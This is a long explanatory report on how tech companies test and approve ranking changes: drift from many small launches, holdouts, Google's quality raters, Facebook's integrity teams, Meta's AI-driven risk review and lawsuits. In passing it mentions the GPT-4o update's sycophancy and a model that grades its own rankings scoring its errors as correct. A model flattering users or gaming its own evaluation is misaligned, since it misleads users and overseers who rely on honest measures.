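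The Netflix researchers avoided this by dividing the users in each of their 123 past tests into several parts. They used a launch rule to choose a version based on all but one part, measured that version's effect in the remaining part, and repeated this until they had left out each part once. This kept a user's random ups and downs from both helping to select a version and inflating its measured benefit.

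The correction changed the comparison between rules as well as the size of the estimated gains. One candidate rule was to launch the version with the largest gain in a new proxy metric, provided that either the old or the new proxy showed a significant improvement. Before the correction, this rule looked far better than a stricter one that considered only the new proxy, but afterward the two looked about equally good.

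The researchers estimated that the more permissive rule would have produced 33% larger gains in Netflix's long-term metric than the existing rule. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. They recommended the rule anyway because it was easy to adopt and the possible gain was large, and Netflix adopted it.

Researchers disagree about how strict such thresholds should be. If a few ideas have very large effects, a company may gain most by running many small tests and launching on weaker evidence. A company that is more concerned about false discoveries may prefer a stricter threshold. A looser threshold also lets more changes launch, and each may add to drift through side effects that the long-term metric does not measure. The threshold's estimated return can leave these effects out.

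### Losses too small to detect

The winner's curse makes gains look larger than they are, but it does not by itself make a product worse. Small losses in a guardrail metric can. Suppose each of 200 launches lowers such a metric by 0.05%. The metric ends at

0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

of its original value, a fall of about 9.5%.

Ordinary tests would rarely detect any of these losses. If the guardrail varies as much between users as daily use did in the earlier example, a test would need about 112 million users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.05%. With 5 million users per group, the loss would be statistically significant only about one time in twelve. Reviewers would usually see "no significant change" reported for the guardrail, and could easily mistake this for evidence that nothing had changed.

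Losses add up like this only if most launches move the guardrail in the same direction. If each launch were equally likely to raise or lower the guardrail by 0.05%, 200 launches would typically move it by about 0.7% in total. But launch metrics and guardrails often conflict, as they did in the Facebook test that Letham and colleagues described. A team that keeps selecting for the launch metric will tend to lower the guardrail, even if every launch stays within the limit.

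A company could find much of this loss in its own records by adding up the guardrail results of all 200 launches. If reviewers had blocked only changes with significant losses, the remaining results would add up to a fall of about 7%, far more than chance would produce. The sum would still understate the true loss, because changes were more likely to pass review if chance made their guardrail results look better than their true effects. The company could also limit the total loss over a year, in addition to the loss from each launch.

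### Baselines that move

Once a change launches, it becomes part of the control version for the next test. After two years and 200 launches, the company has compared each version with the one before it, but it has never compared version 200 with the version it started from.

Adding up the effects measured in each test can give the wrong total, because many tests don't measure a lasting effect. Sigerson and colleagues cite a Pinterest experiment on badges, which mark something new for the user to look at. The badges raised daily users by 7% soon after the test began, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. If a company launches an attention-getting feature every few months and counts only the early effects, it will record much more growth than it has achieved.

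A related problem arises when a company keeps a measured score as the standard for later candidates. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this problem in a system of AI agents that propose ranking changes, where lucky results can add up and look like progress.

A graph of the metric over two years does not solve the problem, because it combines the effects of launches with those of competitors, seasons and changes in who uses the platform. Drift is one possible cause of the decline in interaction that Facebook's teams never managed to explain, but a graph cannot separate it from the other possible causes.

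### Changes that misbehave together

Even if every test measured a lasting effect perfectly, two changes could have a different effect together than they do alone. For example, one change might rank posts higher when they get many comments, and another might notify people when someone replies to their comment. Each might do little harm by itself, but together they could bring people back to a quarrel, where their replies would push it further up other people's feeds.

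If the changes have separate effects *a* and *b*, and *c* is the additional effect of combining them, then

joint effect = *a* + *b* + *c*

Suppose two teams test these changes at the same time, each on a separately chosen 1% of users, so only one user in 10,000 sees both. The tests measure *a* + 0.01*c* and *b* + 0.01*c*, so their sum misses 98% of the interaction. But if the company launches the first change before testing the second, the second test measures *b* + *c*. Testing in sequence can therefore reveal a harmful combination, if the company measures the harm.

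Testing every combination of changes is impossible. Even 200 changes make 19,900 pairs, and *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (2022) reports that changes at large technology companies can combine into billions of versions of a product. A single user may be in hundreds of tests at a time.

Interactions may usually be a minor problem. Eppo, a company that sells software for A/B tests, argues that serious conflicts are usually obvious in advance and that evidence from Microsoft shows unexpected ones are rare and tiny. It also says interactions are rarely the reason a holdout shows a much smaller effect than the summed gains. Eppo has a commercial interest in companies running many tests at once, but the Netflix researchers also considered it reasonable to treat their tests as independent, because most involved modest changes to different parts of the service.

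That reasoning is weaker for changes that all affect the same behaviour. OpenAI later suggested that several changes in the GPT-4o update had each looked beneficial but may together have contributed to sycophancy. Sigerson and colleagues list identifying important interactions as an open problem for long experiments.

### How companies run holdouts, and why they end them

Some holdouts withhold a single feature. Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven platforms test some individual features for three months or longer. YouTube, for example, tested more varied homepage recommendations for over four months and found that their positive effect on the number of daily viewers grew with time.

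A joint holdout withholds several launches together. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes a two-month experiment in which a group of users had two filters that remove out-of-date items switched off. The users who kept both filters dismissed fewer items and engaged more positively, even though the filters left the system with fewer items to choose from. This design measures the filters' combined effect, including any interaction between them, but it cannot show how much each contributed.

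In a cumulative holdout, the company freezes the whole ranking system for one group of users while everyone else keeps receiving new launches. Comparing the two groups measures the combined effect of every change since the freeze, including interactions and side effects.

A small holdout group is enough to detect substantial drift. With the figures used above, a fall of 9.5% would be about five standard errors in a comparison between 10,000 held-out users and 10,000 others. That comparison could reveal a cumulative loss that 200 separate tests, each with millions of users, had mostly missed.

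Keeping the old version running is the greater expense, because engineers have to maintain it while the rest of the product changes, and the held-out users miss improvements. If a year of launches raises revenue per user by 5%, holding back 1% of users costs about 0.05% of annual revenue. When the frozen and current versions learn from shared data, they can also influence each other. A company can prevent this by separating the data, but this may make the experiment unlike a real launch.

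Companies therefore tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes. *SQR* (2018), a guide to releasing changes in stages, says that companies leave most holdouts running for a long time and eventually end them "without any learning". It recommends a holdout only when the company has a clear question, such as whether people need time to discover a feature, or whether a large early gain will last long enough to include in financial forecasts. This advice is sensible for a single feature. But drift is most likely to go unnoticed when nobody has a particular reason to suspect it, so a company following the advice could end the only comparison that would reveal it.

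### Netflix's 60-day holdout

Netflix has published unusually detailed results from a cumulative holdout. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-day experiment with 8,559,252 subscribers between February and April 2025. The control group kept the recommendation system as it was before the experiment. The treatment group received every improvement Netflix released during that time, each of which had passed its own test. The improvements included new model designs, different weights for actions such as plays and ratings in the training data, and specialised ranking models for parts of the app.

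| Measure | Effect of 60 days of launches |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Number of plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Positive ratings given | +0.57% |
| Concentration of recommendations on a few titles | −5.7% |
| Concentration of plays on a few titles | −1.2% |

Together, the launches improved engagement, and the effects stayed stable or grew during the experiment. This is evidence against the idea that approved changes generally cancel one another out. The effect on quality is harder to judge, because people gave more positive ratings in total, but the share of plays that received one fell slightly, as did the share watched for at least 30 minutes. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to start extra titles they liked a little less, and conclude that the average title was of comparable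 quality.

The last two rows of the table are a measured example of drift. Recommendations moved away from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, although Netflix designed none of the changes to do this. The side effect seems harmless, and probably helps viewers with less common tastes. But it was much larger in percentage terms than the effect on viewing time, and a company that tracked only viewing time would have missed it.

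The holdout provides little evidence about longer periods. If days with a play rose by 0.21% every two months for ten years, the total increase would be about 13%. But Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate, from a separate Netflix model, that returning to the main type of algorithm used ten years ago would reduce this measure by only 4%. The gap may simply reflect the different methods, or progress may have been slower in earlier years, or later improvements may partly replace earlier ones. Netflix runs these holdouts periodically, but if each begins with the latest system, the baseline keeps moving, as it does in ordinary tests. Netflix could measure the total directly only by holding back the same users for the whole period.

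### Thin evidence from social platforms

There is little direct evidence of harmful drift at social platforms. The best-documented failures at YouTube and Facebook followed from large, identifiable decisions about what to measure. Drift is plausible at YouTube because it judged its launches largely by watch time from 2012 to 2016. Testing for it would have required keeping some users on the 2012 system and comparing their satisfaction with that of other users four years later. Platforms have published hardly any such comparisons. Sigerson and colleagues, who gathered the industry's knowledge about long-term effects, explicitly excluded the joint effect of many changes.

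In the closest published result, Facebook spent two years testing a ranking without several quality terms, and the loss of activity appeared only after a normal test would have ended. However, Facebook removed a chosen set of terms all at once, so the experiment does not show that its ordinary launches had gradually lowered quality.

Companies probably know more than they have published, since some compare users who received six to twelve months of a team's launches with a holdout group that did not. These comparisons would still miss any drift in what people post, because the holdout group sees the same posts as everyone else.

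## Google Search: human raters beside live experiments

Google uses both user behaviour and human ratings to judge changes to its search engine. It pays people, called quality raters, to assess search results against written guidelines. Their ratings do not rise simply because people click more. YouTube largely lacked a measure like this between 2012 and 2016.

Much of what outsiders know about this process comes from an antitrust case that the US government and nearly every state brought against Google in 2020. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023) records how Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president in charge of search quality, described the process in October 2023. He testified for Google, which had a reason to play down its use of clicks because the government argued that Google's huge store of user data kept competitors out. But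 he was under oath, and the government's lawyers questioned him about Google's internal documents.

### From an idea to a launch

An engineer with an idea for the ranking first tries it on a stored set of, for example, 15,000 queries. Raters have already judged most of the pages that these queries return. The new version usually reorders those pages and adds a few others, so raters need to judge only the additions. If the change adds one new page to the results for each of 750 queries, they judge 750 pages instead of about 150,000. Nayak testified in the afternoon session that engineers need little or no approval for these tests (*Transcript of Bench Trial*, 2023).

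In a side-by-side experiment, raters see the current results next to the proposed ones and say which they prefer and why. This takes longer because they have to make every comparison from scratch. Sullivan (2020), in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better*, gives the example of the query "carrot cake recipe". A rater might check whether a page's instructions are easy to follow, then look up whether the author has cooking credentials or good reviews.

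Google then runs live experiments, which usually start with 0.1% of users, according to its *Improving Search with rigorous testing*. It compares these users with a control group on many metrics, including what they click, how many queries they make, how often they abandon a query and how long they take to click. In a larger test for its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), Google removed news results for 1% of users in eight European countries and compared them with another 1%.

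Finally, experienced engineers and search analysts review the data with legal and privacy experts and decide whether to launch. Google says it launches a change only if it can show that the change makes things better for people. The benefit can be indirect. In 2017, Google cut the click history that one ranking system used from 18 months to 13. It tested the change with raters and with a live experiment that mixed both versions' results into one list to see which version's results people clicked. The tests showed no meaningful change in quality, and Google launched the change because it could then process the data faster.

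### The number of tests

The 2016 figures come from Schwartz's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*, the 2019 figures from Sullivan, and the 2023 figures from Google's page on testing.

| | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests with raters | 130,336 | 383,605 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side experiments | 18,015 | 62,937 | 124,942 |
| Live experiments | 9,800 | over 17,000 | 16,871 |
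| Launches | 1,653 | over 3,600 | 4,781 |

Launches nearly tripled between 2016 and 2023, but side-by-side experiments grew almost sevenfold. Live experiments stopped growing after 2019, and their number per launch fell from about six to three and a half. Google seems to have expanded its testing mainly through raters. But most of the quality tests reuse old ratings, so the count overstates how much new human judgement goes into each launch. In its 2025 report on news, Google said only that its systems allow tens of thousands of randomised trials a year.

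Sullivan takes the gap between the number of live experiments and the number of launches as a sign that only the best improvements reach the public. But the gap is not a rejection rate, because one change may need several experiments. Schwartz points out that Google does not say how many launches affect ranking and how many affect features or page design.

### The quality score

Google combines the ratings into a score from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction, or IS, which is its most important measure of search quality. About 16,000 raters around the world supply the ratings, after studying a public set of guidelines about 160 pages long and passing a test on it. They use the guidelines, which Nayak called "our product spec", to judge whether a result is relevant to the query and comes from a reliable source.

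Google combines the ratings for each query and then combines the queries. If every query counts equally, the score for a set is

IS = (score of query 1 + score of query 2 + …) / number of queries

For example, a change that improves 750 of 15,000 queries by 4 points each raises IS by 0.2 points. For comparison, Nayak estimated that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point.

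Google prefers this score to clicks as its main measure because people click on sensational headlines even when the pages are poor. Nayak said that the results of live experiments tend to look worse when Google slightly improves the quality of the pages it shows. If Google demotes a clickbait page, some users still go looking for it, and the experiment records this as a loss. A launch rule based only on clicks would reject such improvements.

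The score also provides some protection against drift. Google sets annual goals for it, so the company can check whether a year of launches has improved results against a written standard, as well as whether each version beat the previous one. The comparison is imperfect because the standard changes too. In a post about the guidelines, Google says it added examples of hoaxes and misleading pages in 2017, and advice in 2020 on when a dictionary or encyclopedia result is useful. Google has also replaced earlier versions of the score.

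Raters make mistakes that real users would not. According to an internal Google presentation, users may have "hours to years of experience" with a subject, while raters have a few minutes to learn about it. Raters also have to guess what the user wanted. In an example from another Google document, desktop users typed "Norton Pub" to find a publishing company, while mobile users typed it to find a pub. Google asks raters to imagine a typical user, so a result that suits beginners can score well even if experts find it useless.

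Nayak accepted that a higher IS score might not mean better results for every user, but said people in general search more when IS improves. Google had tested this because its staff had believed it "almost as an article of faith". The finding is important evidence that the ratings capture something users care about. But this assumes that more searching is a sign of more helpful results, and Bing's test with faulty search results had shown that sign to be unreliable.

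### Slower pages

IS does not measure how long a page takes to load, and load time was a clear case of drift at Google. Teams that improved the results often added images or extra computation, which made pages slower. A reviewer responsible for speed looked at each launch, but Nayak said that these reviewers "couldn't really stop the launch", because Google gave priority to quality. As a result, delays gradually increased.

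By 2017, results from Microsoft's Bing arrived about 300 milliseconds sooner than Google's, according to the court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024). A quarter of the time, Google's page took more than three seconds to load for certain popular queries. According to an internal slide, Google sounded the alarm every couple of years, "but we keep ending up back here again".

Google set up a project to reduce the delays, and the court judged it a success. Google later gave each team a budget for the delay it could add, which Nayak said seemed to work better. A budget limits the total delay from many launches, not just the delay from each one.

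### Clicks and ratings inside the ranking

Google relies heavily on clicks to rank pages, although it does not use them as its main measure of quality. Its Navboost system stores which results people clicked for each query over the past 13 months, with separate data for different locations and for mobile and desktop users. Google also trains several machine-learning models on clicks and queries.

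Google has had to correct errors that come from using clicks to rank results. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes from the later stage of the case, Nayak described an early signal that compared how often users clicked a link with how often they saw it. People tend to click whatever comes first, so the signal reinforced the existing order until an engineer adjusted it for position. According to the notes, Google avoids simply predicting clicks because they are easy to manipulate and a poor guide to users' experience.

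Ratings also affect ranking, although Google plays this down in public. Nayak confirmed that Google fine-tunes two of its ranking models, RankBrain and RankEmbed BERT, on rater data. The models learn what raters tend to prefer and apply it to pages that no rater has seen. Sullivan writes that Google does not use ratings "directly" for ranking, which is true in the sense that a rater's low mark does not push that particular page down.

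This creates a problem similar to the one with watch time at YouTube. If raters are too easily impressed by pages that look authoritative, the models learn to favour those pages, and the IS score rises as if the results had improved. More ratings of the same kind will not reveal the mistake, though live experiments and user complaints may.

Language models could take over some of the rating, but a model that both ranked and graded pages could score its own errors as correct. According to an internal Google newsletter, the company's language model DeepRank seemed able to learn the common sense that raters use to estimate relevance, but not the knowledge needed to represent users' preferences fully. The court's opinion also cites testimony that a later model, MUM, reached "essentially human-level performance" on some newer scoring metrics. But in October 2023 Nayak agreed that IS was "always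 a human metric". Notes of a January 2025 call describe Google redesigning search to give language models a larger role in finding, ranking and presenting results, but do not mention rating. The court evidence therefore shows models learning from raters but not replacing them, though Google's practice may have changed since.

### What happened when Google made its results worse

For about three months in 2020, Google deliberately weakened parts of its search ranking, including Navboost and the system that handles synonyms. The experiment tested the effect of a 1-point drop in IS, which Nayak estimated to be about twice the drop from losing Wikipedia. The court reports that global search revenue fell by only 0.66% to 0.99%.

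Judge Amit Mehta took this as evidence of monopoly power. In his findings of fact, he wrote that a significant loss of quality would not cause a significant loss of revenue. Later in the opinion, he wrote that Google "would not lose search revenue." That goes further than the study, which did find a loss.

Ryan Moulton, the Google engineer who set up the experiments, disputed the judge's reading in May 2025, in posts on X that Search Engine Roundtable collected. He said the judge had mistaken large numbers for small ones, and that people attempt fewer tasks when search results are worse. Google's revenue from search and related services exceeded $162 billion in 2022, so a similar percentage loss of revenue, though it looks small, would come to between $1.1 billion and $1.6 billion a year.

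Moulton also argued that comparing the quality score with growth understates the true effect, because both measurements are noisy. If analysts fit a line through many experiments, random error in the quality score flattens it:

measured effect = true effect × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

Here *V* is the variation in true quality between experiments and *E* is the variation from measurement error. If the two are equal, the measured effect is half the true one. This objection matters if Google estimated the revenue loss from such a line, and Nayak's account of a "linear relationship" between IS and growth suggests it did. Nayak also warned that the relationship might not hold for larger changes, since a much worse search engine could lose far more users.

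There are other reasons not to treat the figure as the full cost of worse search. Google was the default search engine on most American devices, so three months may have been too short for dissatisfied users to leave. Revenue can also hide harm, as it did in the faulty Bing test. The comparison with Wikipedia is also rough, since Moulton knew of no experiment that had removed Wikipedia. The study is therefore weak evidence about what Google would lose over several years, but it suggests that a company judging launches by a few months of revenue could easily miss a substantial loss of quality.

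### Search growth and advertising

Google says it keeps its search and advertising teams apart. Moulton said the separation was so strict that he never learned how his experiments affected advertising revenue. Senior managers were less insulated from revenue concerns. In early 2019, an internal Google email declared a "code yellow", or emergency, over search revenue and named slow query growth as one cause. The email also said the company prided itself on not asking its teams to worry about revenue.

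Ben Gomes, then head of search, wrote to colleagues on 6 February 2019 that they were "getting too close to the money", although he thought it was good to aim for more queries and more users (Gomes, 2019). Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs May Explain Why Search Sucks So Bad Now* reports that he also objected to the number of queries as a metric, because a better search engine should answer people in fewer attempts and Google could raise the number by switching off its spelling correction.

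Gomes testified that he did not think Google would go that far. He and Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of advertising, agreed to count groups of queries instead. Much like Bing's sessions per user, such a metric should give less credit for repeated attempts at the same task.

In The Star's *Google’s 2019 ‘Code Yellow’ blurred line between search, ads* (2023), a Google spokesperson said that neither the company's advertising systems nor its ads affect the unpaid results. The emails do not contradict this, because they do not show that anyone worsened the ranking to earn more, but revenue did influence other launch plans. MediaPost's *Emails Show Google Ads, Search, Chrome Execs Plotting To Boost Revenue* describes executives discussing how to launch a new mobile layout sooner so that it would help revenue before the quarter ended. Rater scores cannot prevent this pressure, since managers still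 decide which projects get staff and how soon they launch.

### What raters cannot judge

Even without commercial pressure, raters can miss harm because they judge results for one query at a time. Suppose an anxious person searches for the symptoms of a rare disease forty times in a week. Every result could come from a reputable hospital and earn a high rating, while the searching makes them more anxious. No rater sees the forty searches together, and a live experiment might count them as healthy use. Expert testers of chatbots face a similar difficulty if they judge separate conversations rather than months of use.

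Raters are also poorly placed to see how Google changes the web. In the 2025 call, Nayak recalled that advertisers had built "content farms", large sites full of useless pages designed to attract search traffic. One of Google's signals treated links to a page as a sign of quality, and engineers had to develop new signals to promote better content. Raters can mark down a bad page, but their ratings don't account for good pages that were never written. If good pages disappear from the web, the current and proposed rankings both suffer, so a side-by-side experiment will not reveal the loss. Moulton thought this had already happened to some extent. He attributed complaints about Google's results partly to higher expectations, but also said that "the market for actually writing content has basically disappeared".

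An average score can also hide a serious failure. Nayak mentioned reports that Google had shown a Holocaust denier's page as the top result for the query "did the Holocaust occur". In a set of 15,000 queries, a drop from 90 to 10 in that query's score would lower IS by about 0.005 points, and the set might not include the query. Google changed its ranking so that reliable results came first.

Cases like this also depend on what results the company wants to show. Nayak said that a range of results may be suitable for "Michael Jordan", but that a question about whether the Holocaust happened needs a more careful approach. Google has to write the rule for raters to apply. Because Google publishes its guidelines, outsiders can at least read the standard and object to it. With Facebook's MSI, the public learned the points for each interaction only when Haugen disclosed the company's documents.

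## Internal review and the power to stop a launch

Google's quality raters provide evidence about a change, but other people decide whether to launch it. Most safety and privacy reviewers at large platforms are in a similar position. How much they can protect users depends on what happens when they object to a change that improves the launch metric.

A reviewer who can only advise may object, but the product team can still launch. A reviewer who can delay a launch can make the team wait until the review is finished or the team has fixed a problem. A reviewer with a veto can prevent the launch altogether. Google's speed reviewers could only advise, and its pages became slower for years. The testers who had doubts about OpenAI's GPT-4o update could also only advise, and OpenAI launched it anyway.

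YouTube's policy staff had little more power in February 2018, when managers rejected their proposal to restrict the trending page. During the billion-hour drive, changes likely to reduce watch time needed extra agreement inside the company, so the additional review in effect protected watch time.

### Facebook's integrity teams

Facebook's integrity teams worked on misinformation, hate speech and other harmful content. Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that any ranking system gets exploited, and that the integrity team's job was to find out how and limit the damage. A civic integrity team dealt with elections and political content until Facebook dissolved it in December 2020 and moved its staff to other teams.

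Much of the harm these teams worked on came from Facebook's existing ranking, so a veto over new launches would not have removed it. The teams had to launch changes of their own, which needed approval from the same people as everyone else's. In *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), several employees said they often had to show that a fix would neither anger powerful partisans nor slow Facebook's growth.

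Zuckerberg had the last word on important changes. In April 2020, he refused to remove downstream MSI more broadly if doing so would materially reduce MSI. But he could approve a safety change quickly. Days after the November 2020 election, employees showed him that false claims about the vote were spreading widely. He agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", a secret score that Facebook assigned to publishers based on signals about their journalism. This made large mainstream publishers more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees wanted to keep this "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said Facebook had never planned to make the emergency changes permanent.

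Policy executives could apparently block changes too. One proposed tool, "correct the record", would have told people that they had interacted with false news and directed them to a fact-check. Facebook already did this for Covid-19 misinformation. According to two people familiar with the discussions, policy executives vetoed the proposal because they feared most of the notifications would go to people who had shared stories from right-wing sites. Two people also said the policy team restricted a system for demoting "hate bait", meaning posts that provoke hateful comments without breaking the rules. Facebook used it only in groups, not on publishers' pages.

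Rosen disputed these explanations. He said that "correct the record" had worked less well than hoped, and that demoting pages for their followers' comments could punish publishers unfairly. Opponents could flood a page with toxic comments to reduce its reach. This objection to the design is reasonable, and the sources were anonymous, but Rosen did not dispute that Facebook had dropped one tool and restricted the other. The policy team also had to deal with politicians who disliked Facebook's ranking. Republican leaders had complained about it in June 2018 at a meeting that included Joel Kaplan, the head of global public policy.

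### Posts that were "bad for the world"

The same New York Times report describes experiments whose results Facebook's engineers and data scientists posted internally in November 2020. They had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Widely seen posts were more likely to get a "bad" rating. The team then trained a model to predict which posts users would rate "bad for the world", and demoted those posts in the feed.

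The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but it also reduced sessions, the number of times people opened Facebook, which executives watched closely. Employees wrote in an internal summary that the results were good except for the fall in sessions, "which motivated us to try a different approach". The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds and did not reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it.

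A wider demotion can remove fewer views of bad posts. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group of users would normally see 1,000 posts, once each. If the first version halves views of the worst 100, it removes 50 views. If the second version covers the worst 200 but cuts their views by only 10%, it removes 20.

Sessions were a guardrail metric here. The team changed the first version after seeing the results, so no executive had to veto it. This kind of influence is hard to find in a record of launch decisions because it affects which proposals reach the meeting. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never made a feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent. That may be true of the final decisions, but according to the summary, the team tried something weaker because sessions fell.

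The result doesn't prove that the stronger version was better for users. People may call a post bad for the world because they disagree with it, and a model trained on their answers could demote legitimate political opinions. Roose and colleagues don't report how much sessions fell or how long the test lasted. The fall might have been temporary, as it was in Facebook's notification experiment.

### Research review and privacy review

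Facebook has also reviewed experiments before they start. In January 2012 it hid some positive or negative posts from about 689,000 users for a week to see whether this changed the emotions in their own posts. The study caused an outcry when it appeared in 2014, because the users had not known they were taking part. That October Facebook announced a stricter review for research on particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or on deeply personal subjects, such as mental health. A panel of senior researchers and staff from engineering, legal, privacy and policy would examine these proposals before the research could begin.

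The panel could therefore at least delay a sensitive study. But its purpose was to protect people during research, and an ordinary test of ranking weights doesn't involve a particular group or an especially personal subject. A launch can also cause harm that the experiment didn't, if the harm appears only after publishers adapt or users have had the change for a year.

Privacy review had more power over launches, because US regulators required it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. The settlement required the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before release, and to undergo independent assessments every two years until 2040. Facebook, now called Meta, says it has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019 (Meta, 2025). A privacy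 committee of its board meets at least quarterly.

People carried out nearly all of Meta's privacy reviews, which also covered harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reports that product updates could not go out to billions of users until the risk assessors approved them. This was the closest thing Meta's ordinary reviewers had to a veto. But the legal requirement was narrower than the review. A ranking change that promotes quarrels may use no new personal data, so a privacy assessor might have no grounds to stop it.

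### Meta's automated risk review

Meta began to reduce the reviewers' power in early 2025. In *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases*, Huang reported that, according to an internal post, privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches. Product teams would decide which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product. Executives thought the reviews had slowed launches.

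In May 2025, Allyn and Bond described internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and the requirements for dealing with them. The team would then confirm for itself that it had met those requirements. People would review some projects, such as those involving new risks, but the product team would decide whether to ask for a human review.

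The change therefore replaced a human assessor with a machine and gave the product team two decisions that someone outside the team used to make. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges them partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

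Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed it was considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, made a good case for some automation. She said that people can only do so much in a given time and that automated flags could reduce duplicated work, but she also thought the systems would need human checks.

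Meta went ahead with the plan. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organisation in October 2025. AI would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review high or novel risks. By March 2026 Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, had described a wider "Risk Review" with AI at its core in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026). He wrote that AI does a first pass in most cases and that experts check its accuracy. AI can also scan a proposal while engineers are still writing the code, when problems are easier to fix. He said the goal was to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default".

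Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year, so the quality of the audits matters. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose it automates 27,000 reviews, 1% of them involve a serious risk, and the system misses a tenth of those. Then 27 of the risky changes pass. If auditors recheck a random 5% of the automated decisions, they will find one or two of the 27 on average, possibly only after launch. A random audit helps Meta estimate how often its system fails, but it is a poor way to catch individual failures. Auditors would do better to focus on changes that affect ranking or children, even if the system has rated them low-risk.

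Human reviewers miss risks too, and Protti says the new process is faster and more accurate. But he gives no error rates for either method, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta has improved its reviews or mainly made them cheaper. Meta also disputes who oversees the settlement that made privacy review compulsory. In November 2026, a lawyer for the company argued that only a federal court in Washington, not the FTC, has jurisdiction over it, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

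### Safety and engagement in court

Lawsuits have given outsiders another view of these decisions, because plaintiffs can obtain internal documents. The states that sued Meta relied heavily on its own research and communications, according to the advocacy group EPIC. But lawyers choose which passages to quote, and their claims remain allegations until a court rules on them.

The clearest example of safety staff losing an argument comes from a plaintiffs' brief in the federal litigation, made public in November 2025. It alleges that in 2019 researchers recommended making teenagers' Instagram accounts private by default, which would make it harder for strangers to contact them. Meta's growth team estimated that the change would lose Instagram 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. The brief says the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all supported the change, but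 Meta did not launch it that year. Meta says the plaintiffs rely on selected quotations.

Instagram made new accounts private by default for users under 16 in 2021, and extended this to many more teenagers in 2024. If the brief is accurate, five departments could advise, but even together they could not get a safety change launched over the growth team's estimate. The delay also shows why a pre-launch veto is not enough, since public accounts for teenagers were already the default and Meta could keep them by not acting.

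At a trial in August 2026, a witness went further and alleged that some of Meta's safety tools were "designed to fail" (Digital Journal, *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'*, 2026). Such intent is harder to establish than a decision to put growth first. The table lists the outcomes of the main cases.

| Case | Outcome in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found both companies negligent and set damages at $6 million | Judge refused a new trial in June; both companies appealed in July |
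| New Mexico against Meta, child safety | Jury verdict of $375 million, then a further $567 million from the judge | Meta said it would appeal |
| US states against Meta, federal court in Oakland | Settlement of up to $17.1 billion, with no admission of wrongdoing | Judge approved it on 26 August |
| New Mexico against Meta, privacy | Penalty of $25 billion | Meta said it would appeal |

Half of the $6 million in the Los Angeles case was punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The sum is trivial for either company, but the verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, and 3,000 awards of that size would cost $18 billion. An American law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. The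 companies' lawyers still questioned whether the case conflicted with the law.

The law also limited what New Mexico could obtain. The jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The state wanted changes to the recommendation systems as well as money. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) reports that the judge refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms because this might conflict with Section 230 and the constitutional right to free speech. He did require work on identifying users under 13. In New Mexico's later privacy case, a jury found that Meta had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, so the $25 billion penalty offers little guidance on how Meta should approve ranking changes.

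The Oakland settlement changes the product more directly. It requires Meta to limit teenagers' access at night, hide like counts by default, and offer an option to switch to a chronological feed (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta will pay $12 billion regardless, but the remaining $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar obligations. If they do, Meta will also tighten its own limits. Meta (2026) says the protections will be truly effective only if its competitors adopt them. A company that restricts teenagers' use on its own may lose them to another app, so it has a commercial reason to reject such changes even when its safety staff are right.

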